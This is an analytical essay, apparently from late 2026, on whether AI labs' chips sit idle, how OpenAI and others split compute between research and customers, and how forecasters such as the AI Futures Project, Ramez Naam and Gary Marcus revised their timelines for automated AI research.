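Revenue per gigawatt hardly changed, while revenue per unit of computing power fell by about 40%, because newer chips do more with the same electricity. Neither trend shows that chips were idle. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and development, which earns nothing at first, and 95% of ChatGPT users didn't pay. If a company moved chips from customers to AI researchers, its revenue per chip would fall while its research sped up.

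OpenAI's "compute margin" avoids part of this problem by including only paying users. It is the share of revenue left after the cost of running models for them. It rose from 52% at the end of 2024 to 70% in October 2025, according to *OpenAI reports better margins on business sales amid push for AI dominance* (Bergen, 2025). The cost of running models for these users therefore fell from 48 to 30 cents per dollar of revenue. Fuller use of chips could explain this, but so could cheaper chips, smaller models or higher prices. The figures come from one unnamed person, and OpenAI did not release them.

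Rental prices are more informative about whether powered chips are allocated to jobs. In October 2026, an index for Nvidia's B200 chip, which excludes the largest cloud companies, stood at $6.01 per chip-hour, about 40% above its January low. At that price, an owner who left 72 chips idle would forgo about $10,400 a day, so owners have good reason to rent out any chips they can switch on. High rents are therefore indirect evidence that allocation is high among powered chips. Many other chips could still be in storage, because stored chips don't add to the rental supply and so don't lower rents.

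The A100, a chip from 2020, still rents for a substantial price. Old chips that remain in use make the total stock larger than recent purchases suggest, but the difference is small while purchases grow quickly. If purchases triple each year, extending a chip's useful life from three years to six adds only about 4% to the stock. If purchases stop growing, the same extension eventually doubles the stock.

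### How laboratories divide their compute

A fully used chip might be serving customers, training a model for release, testing an idea or running an AI system that does research. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which 9.6% went to the final training runs of released models. The rest included experiments, generating training data and training models that OpenAI never released, though people often describe all of it as experiments.

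The same pattern appears at MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that published accounts before going public in January 2026. Final runs took 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. A company that follows others should need less trial and error, so final runs should take a larger share of its spending. MiniMax's share fits that expectation, but Z.ai's doesn't.

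The method depends on utilisation. Denain and Wu start from the arithmetic in a training run and convert it into money:

cost = [arithmetic ÷ (peak per second × MFU × 3,600)] × price per chip-hour

A run of 10²⁴ operations costs $1.6 million at an MFU of 35% and $3.7 million at 15%, on chips that rent for $2 an hour and have a peak of 989 trillion operations per second. The assumed MFU alone could therefore throw off the estimated share of final runs by a factor of two.

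Spending also overstates the share of arithmetic that goes to experiments, because chips sit idle between trial runs and while researchers debug failures. Suppose experiments take 90% of spending and average 15% of the chips' peak speed, while final runs take the other 10% and average 35%. Experiments would then do 79% of the arithmetic, which is less than their share of spending but still most of the total.

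Epoch AI projected that OpenAI would spend about $9 billion on research compute in 2025, but there is no comparable public breakdown for 2026. The clearest sign of a change is that the share of research compute used for internal coding inference rose 100-fold in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026). The share must have started below 1%, since it can't exceed 100%. If it is now 20%, it started at 0.2%.

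Internal use of agents, measured in tokens, grew only about 22-fold over the same period. Either each token took much more compute, perhaps because staff had moved to larger models, or the two figures cover different groups of users. OpenAI cautions that neither figure measures research progress.

In a later survey, OpenAI asked researchers how much they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's compute and, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. If the earlier weights (two-thirds for compute and one-third for staff) are used as exponents, the first answer implies that agents raise research effort about 1.3-fold ((1 ÷ 0.7)^(2/3)), and the second about 1.2-fold ((1 ÷ 0.6)^(1/3)). These estimates rest on researchers' guesses about a short period, but they are far below what growth in tokens might suggest.

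### When OpenAI restricted its best model

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on Astra to more secure research environments because the model might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed. The number allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decrease. These figures imply that Astra-class models had about a quarter of the chips before the decrease.

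| Chips, per 100 allocated before the restriction | Before | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 |

The total fell by only about 2% even though work on OpenAI's strongest model had dropped by more than half, so researchers evidently had other work ready for almost all the chips. That makes it unlikely that OpenAI normally leaves many of its research chips idle. It also shows that we can learn little about research from a utilisation rate.

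The replacement work may have been less valuable, but OpenAI did not measure this. If each chip moved to another model did work worth half as much as before, the restriction reduced the value of this research by about 9% rather than 2%.

The timing is a further complication because OpenAI had shut down part of its training system on 20 July and was still recovering. If other models' allocation would have risen by 5% anyway, the restriction caused only 12.2 points of the 17.2% increase, and substitution offset about 60% of the decrease. A longer series that included each team's allocation before July would help settle how much of the increase was substitution.

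### Why busy chips are ambiguous

If nearly all of a company's chips are busy, it may have plenty of productive work for them. It may also have too few chips, so adding AI researchers would only make the queue longer. Or it may be filling the chips with experiments that aren't worth running.

Very high utilisation can slow research because jobs wait longer to start. In the simplest model of a queue, with one machine and jobs that arrive at random, the average wait is u ÷ (1 − u) times the average job length, where u is the share of time the machine is busy. At 50% utilisation the average wait is as long as the average job, at 80% it is four times as long, and at 95% it is 19 times as long. Large clusters have much shorter waits at the same utilisation, but their waits still rise steeply near 100%. A company that wants quick results from its experiments may sensibly keep some chips free.

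Three other measurements would help show why chips are busy.

| Why chips are busy | Wait for a chip | Experiments completed | Average gain per experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of productive work | Short | Rise with capacity | Steady or rising |
| Too few chips | Getting longer | Flat, while proposals multiply | Steady or rising, as only the best ideas run |
| Weak experiments fill spare chips | Short | Rise | Falls |

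Companies already have the scheduling records they need for the first two. For the third, they could use the compute that each successful change saves. In the rental market, chip-hours sold can similarly help explain a rise in rents. If hours sold rise too, demand is growing, but if they stay flat, the supply of powered chips has stalled.

### Patterns to watch for

The forecaster who starts at 20% could use the following rough chances for the period to the end of 2028.

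| Observation | Chance if a self-sustaining acceleration is coming | Chance if it is not | Forecast if it appears | Forecast if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI capital spending doubles from its 2026 level | 80% | 70% | 22% | 14% |
| AI-made changes get 50% more work from the same hardware in a year | 55% | 35% | 28% | 15% |
| AI researchers use over a third of a company's research compute, and the gain per experiment doesn't fall | 50% | 15% | 45% | 13% |
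| A company's progress keeps speeding up for a year in which its useful computing work doesn't grow | 35% | 5% | 64% | 15% |
| Many powered chips stand idle, and rents fall by half | 10% | 25% | 9% | 23% |

Higher capital spending should barely raise her forecast, because investors may pay for more chips either way. A larger share of computing for AI researchers is more informative, unless it only reflects cheap tokens and wasteful habits. The condition on the gain per experiment guards against that.

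Progress that speeds up without more computation would be the strongest evidence in the table. To confirm this, an auditor would need a full year of data on the company's powered capacity, how that capacity was allocated, and the share of peak performance it achieved, because any of these could rise sharply while the number of chips stayed flat.

Idle chips should lead a forecaster to lower her forecast of AI self-improvement only if they have power and nobody wants to use them. If they are idle because they lack electricity, she should expect progress to be delayed rather than reduced. If progress suddenly accelerates in 2027 or 2028 after several gigawatts of new power come online, she should subtract what the newly running chips would have produced with the same researchers and the same AI before counting the acceleration as evidence of self-improvement.

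## How published forecasts have responded to evidence

In the week after METR published its report on Anthropic in November 2026, several forecasters brought forward their dates for automated AI research by a year or more. Others read the same report and expected no intelligence explosion. Most of their disagreements come from a few assumptions about what the evidence measures.

### The April revision

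The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In early 2026 the group was mainly forecasting when an "automated coder" would arrive. An AI company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published on 2 April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The main evidence was METR's time horizon, which both men had thought was doubling every 5.5 months. After seeing newer models and METR's revised tests, Kokotajlo changed his estimate to 4 months and Lifland changed his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years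 of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

Cutting the requirement to a third removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at Kokotajlo's new rate. So up to a third of his 18-month shift came from a new opinion about how much is required, and a reader who doesn't share that opinion should change their forecast by less.

Lee noted on the same day that METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice the estimate for the previous leader, released two months earlier, and that METR's own staff were calling the measurement extremely noisy. He thought the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact. METR's later tests, in which horizons doubled roughly every 3.6 months, support the forecasters' view that the acceleration was real.

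### Three anchors for an automated coder

By August the group had become less satisfied with time horizons. Nobody knows which horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagree about whether the doublings will get faster. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) therefore adds coding uplift and revenue as alternative anchors, which are quantities that forecasters can measure now and project forward until they reach the level expected of an automated coder.

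The uplift anchor gets the most weight. Uplift minus 1 is the extra output that engineers get from AI. If the extra output grows exponentially,

months to wait = d × log₂[(U − 1) ÷ (u − 1)]

where u is uplift now, U is the uplift of an automated coder, and d is the doubling time of the extra output. Kokotajlo's medians are 2 for u, 20 for U and 5 months for d. The extra output has to grow 19-fold, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table counts from mid-August 2026 and changes one of his numbers at a time.

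| Uplift now | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2029 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 10 months | 20 | February 2030 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | September 2028 |

The choice of endpoint hardly affects this forecast, which is the anchor's big advantage over time horizons. The doubling time affects it a lot, and the evidence for it is poor. Surveys of Anthropic's staff put uplift at 1.25 and then, seven months later, at 4. That would mean the extra output doubled every two months, which the forecasters lengthen to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. The doubling time is still right if staff always exaggerate the extra output by the same factor, but it is too short if they exaggerate more as they forget what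 working without AI was like. Kokotajlo settled on five months, partly out of deference to other researchers.

For the revenue anchor, the forecasters fit a curve relating the leading AI company's revenue to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points, and the score has been rising by about 15 points a year. They then guess the revenue of a company that has just built an automated coder. But revenue depends on profit margins and on how much compute a company gives to customers, so a company that moved chips from research to serving customers could look closer to automation while its research slowed. To allow for some of this, they assume revenue will grow only five- to sevenfold a year. At sixfold a year, revenue would take about 15 months to grow tenfold, instead of 12.

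Kokotajlo was struck that all three anchors gave him nearly the same date, and became somewhat more confident as a result. He had guessed the inputs without working out what dates they would give. But he guessed all of them himself, and horizons, uplift and revenue all rise when coding models improve, so the anchors' agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among three unrelated measurements. The forecasters admit that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

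The August medians were only slightly earlier than April's. Lifland still set his forecast somewhat later than the model's, because distrusting the previous model had worked well for him. Brendan Halstead thought a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was overconfident and lowered it to 60%. The group compared events with *AI 2027* and found that progress was 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario, up from about 65% in April. Uplift was well behind the other measures.

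### The November revision

Forecasts had moved earlier by November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. A company has one when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given this a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland's own earlier median was about 2030, according to a quote from him in thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*. The update also gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

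The biggest reason was METR's report. Lifland and colleagues used METR's estimates to calculate that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, an acceleration that large by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance. They estimated that AI's effect on research was five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

They then tried several ways of projecting the new data.

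| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff-reported uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rising gain in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the model's runs with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November | February 2027 |

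Restricting the runs to those that also show an acceleration of only 1.2-fold in May makes the last date later. These runs are also in the extreme tail of a model that has just made a large error, and the forecasters don't yet know why. The error might come from a part of the model that also determines how quickly an acceleration grows.

The other dates depend heavily on Anthropic. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate of the pace for all developers together is only 1.4. If AI caused 80% of that acceleration too, its contribution would be about 1.3-fold. thezvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, so an industry-wide contribution of that size would hardly be a surprise.

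OpenAI's figures suggest the same conclusion. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI used a measure similar to METR's main one and found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress. Anthropic may be ahead in using AI for research, or it may have been catching up with its competitors in ways that can't continue. Forecasters who think Anthropic is ahead can reasonably extend its trend, since the leading company determines when the milestone arrives.

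thezvi thinks many people reacted to METR's report because they had ignored earlier evidence. Anthropic had itself estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5-fold six weeks before. This is partly fair, but forecasters had good reason to discount a company's own figure, and METR's staff had not expected to find much. thezvi made only minor changes, and puts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development down.

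That condition could make the forecasts hard to score. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported a call by Anthropic's chief executive for a voluntary slowdown. If the companies do slow down and 2027 passes without the milestone, nobody will know whether the forecast was wrong. The forecasters could guard against this by also publishing what they expect for a given amount of training compute.

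### Naam's case for a slower path

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam used OpenAI's September data to estimate that its agents had an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes when working without help. July's results were much the same as those for the first seven months of 2026 combined. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, agents succeeded alone only 86% of the time. ECI scores implied a horizon of about 4 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, 16 times as long as Naam's estimate, and *AI 2027* had projected 11 hours for July, 44 times as long.

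Naam concluded that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. That puts its present strength at 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 is the threshold. The rough figure derived earlier from Cunningham and colleagues' estimates is 0.56, but it falls to about 0.2 if AI speeds up only the staff's work and the rest of the progress comes from compute, so the two estimates are closer than they look. Naam also warned that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be underestimating it too.

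By November Naam had OpenAI's longer series and a similar chart from Google, and he held to his view. He finds that ECI scores now imply a horizon 41 times longer than agents achieve at Google, compared with 33 times at OpenAI. He accepts METR's finding that Anthropic sped up, but he attributes much of it to catching up. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though they do not determine how much of it AI caused.

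Agents may still be improving even when their 80% horizon is flat. Suppose 15% of requests are too vague for anyone to complete. To succeed on 80% of all requests, an agent then needs a 94% success rate on the rest, which it can only manage on very short tasks. If 20% of requests are too vague, the horizon is zero however good the agent is. Naam's November figure allows for such requests, but he has to estimate how common they are. This problem has less effect on results for longer tasks, which improved a lot between March and October.

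Naam and the AI Futures Project could both be right about the present. People still direct Anthropic's research, and an agent that fails often can speed them up a lot as long as they notice the failures. Naam's evidence matters more for the next step, when agents work without human direction. If a superhuman AI researcher has to be 80% reliable on tasks lasting a working week, OpenAI's horizon must grow 150-fold from 16 minutes. To get there by the end of 2027, it would have to double about every two months, compared with every 3.6 months on METR's tests. Agents that check each other's work could manage with a shorter horizon, but only if they catch most of the mistakes.

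In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a forecaster who expects faster progress estimates a much smaller gap. The forecaster thinks the horizon on typical internal tasks at AI companies is only two or three times shorter than METR's, and that the gap is not growing quickly. For software tasks that are easy to check, the forecaster had predicted horizons about four times as long as METR's, but now thinks they are about 20 times as long and considers over 100 times plausible.

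This estimate uses the 50% horizon and Naam uses the 80% one, which explains only part of the disagreement. OpenAI's agents succeed alone on 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, so their 50% horizon is probably two to three hours. If recent models reach about 40 hours on METR's tests, the gap is still roughly 15-fold. Specialists work faster than newcomers, which could account for most of that gap. Timing both groups on a sample of OpenAI's tasks would be a cheap way to test this.

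### Opposite conclusions from one result

In May 2026, METR put Mythos Preview's 50% time horizon at 16 hours or more. The forecaster Peter Wildeford was worried because METR could no longer measure the limits of such a model. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus looked at the same chart and saw plenty of room for improvement on METR's tasks, because models still fail many of them when required to succeed 80% or 95% of the time. He regards reliability as the main problem with generative AI and thinks a chart based on 50% success doesn't address it.

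They accept the same number but disagree about whether the horizons for more reliable performance stay a fixed time behind the 50% horizon. If all the horizons on the curve fitted earlier to Mythos Preview's results double every four months, the 80% horizon reaches 16 hours in about 10 months, the 95% horizon in 20 and the 99% horizon in 32. Marcus's objection would then delay the alarming result by less than three years. He replies that without data at 95% or 99%, nobody knows that those curves will keep rising. The slow growth in Naam's data gives his reply some support.

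Participants in an early 2026 discussion on the forum LessWrong split differently. *Sparks of RSI?* begins with the observation that long-running agents have started to improve themselves with little prompting. One participant expects artificial general intelligence before 2028, arguing that researchers were already about 20% faster and that AI labour can substitute for enough compute to keep the acceleration going. Another agrees that automating routine AI research is the most likely route to an early explosion, but still has a median forecast of 2032–2033.

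The second participant thinks most of the probability lies in breakthroughs that need more compute, so signs of automation don't change this forecaster's estimate of how likely those breakthroughs are. The forecaster looks at chips instead, and news that Nvidia's next generation would do more training per unit of electricity than expected supported a forecast of continued compute growth through 2029. The two participants disagree mainly about whether labour and compute are substitutes. A trial that gave teams ten times the labour and a tenth of the compute would therefore do more to resolve this disagreement than another year of agent demonstrations.

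### Interviews, panels and crowds

In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The researchers broadly agreed that agents would improve at coding, then mathematics and eventually AI development, turning from assistants into autonomous developers. They disagreed about what would happen after that and how soon. Field (2026), in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, reports that company researchers worry more about automating their own jobs than any others.

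The coding milestone has largely arrived, since Claude writes most of Anthropic's merged code. The mathematics milestone has too, at least for problems with checkable proofs. Mother Jones describes leading models as already superhuman at mathematics, and reports that an Anthropic mathematician claims to have proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. Autonomous AI development has not arrived. None of Anthropic's research was at the fully autonomous level in August 2026, although The Indian Express quotes METR as seeing "some signs" of a larger role for autonomous work soon. These results do little to show whose forecasts were right, because nearly everyone Field and colleagues interviewed expected the early milestones.

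Groups of forecasters tend to give later dates. In a pilot survey in August 2025, METR asked about a threefold acceleration of AI progress by 2029. Experts gave it a 20% chance, and superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, gave it 8%. If a doubling of the pace by late 2026 is four times as likely when the threefold acceleration is coming as when it isn't, then METR's finding, taken at face value, should raise the experts' forecast to 50% and the superforecasters' to 26%.

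The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panels in April and May 2026 about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The institute thinks recent benchmark results show that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The Decoder reported in May that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of AI building its successor with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028. The two forecasts don't directly contradict each other, because AI could build its successor without human involvement while remaining worse than good professionals in dozens of occupations.

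As of July 2026, forecasters on the public site Metaculus expected the first general AI system in October 2032. The median on this question has sometimes moved later while benchmark scores were rising. This may be reasonable, because the system must also assemble a model car from instructions, and better scores in coding and mathematics are weak evidence of when a robot will be able to do that.

Some of the most alarming recent statements give no probability. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, as saying there is a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very many people or overthrows the government. If no such disaster happens by May 2027, that could count against a forecast of 60% but hardly against one of 5%, and readers can't tell which is closer to what he meant.

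### Signals missing from the forecasts

The AI Futures Project now uses company surveys, automation levels, revenue and an outside audit, and Naam uses unaided success on real tasks. None of the forecasts described here uses a measured rate of undetected mistakes. They also don't include a randomised comparison of AI labour and compute, because no company has published one. The August forecast includes revenue but not customers' net productivity gains, which affect how long the revenue can keep growing.

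Lifland and Halstead rely on judgement alone to account for physical research in their forecasts. Lifland speeds up the later stages of his forecast to allow for AI that designs and makes hardware, and in some of his simulations Halstead caps how long those stages can last. Neither uses data on how long new chips take to design or how often the first batch fails.

Hardware utilisation is also missing, and it could matter soon. Halstead described the August model's input data as rough and not updated since December 2025, and expected AI spending to be higher than in those data. If much of that spending goes on chips that sit unused for lack of electricity, raising the model's compute in proportion to spending would make its dates too early. The forecasters could avoid this error by using only the research computing capacity that has power, if companies published that figure.
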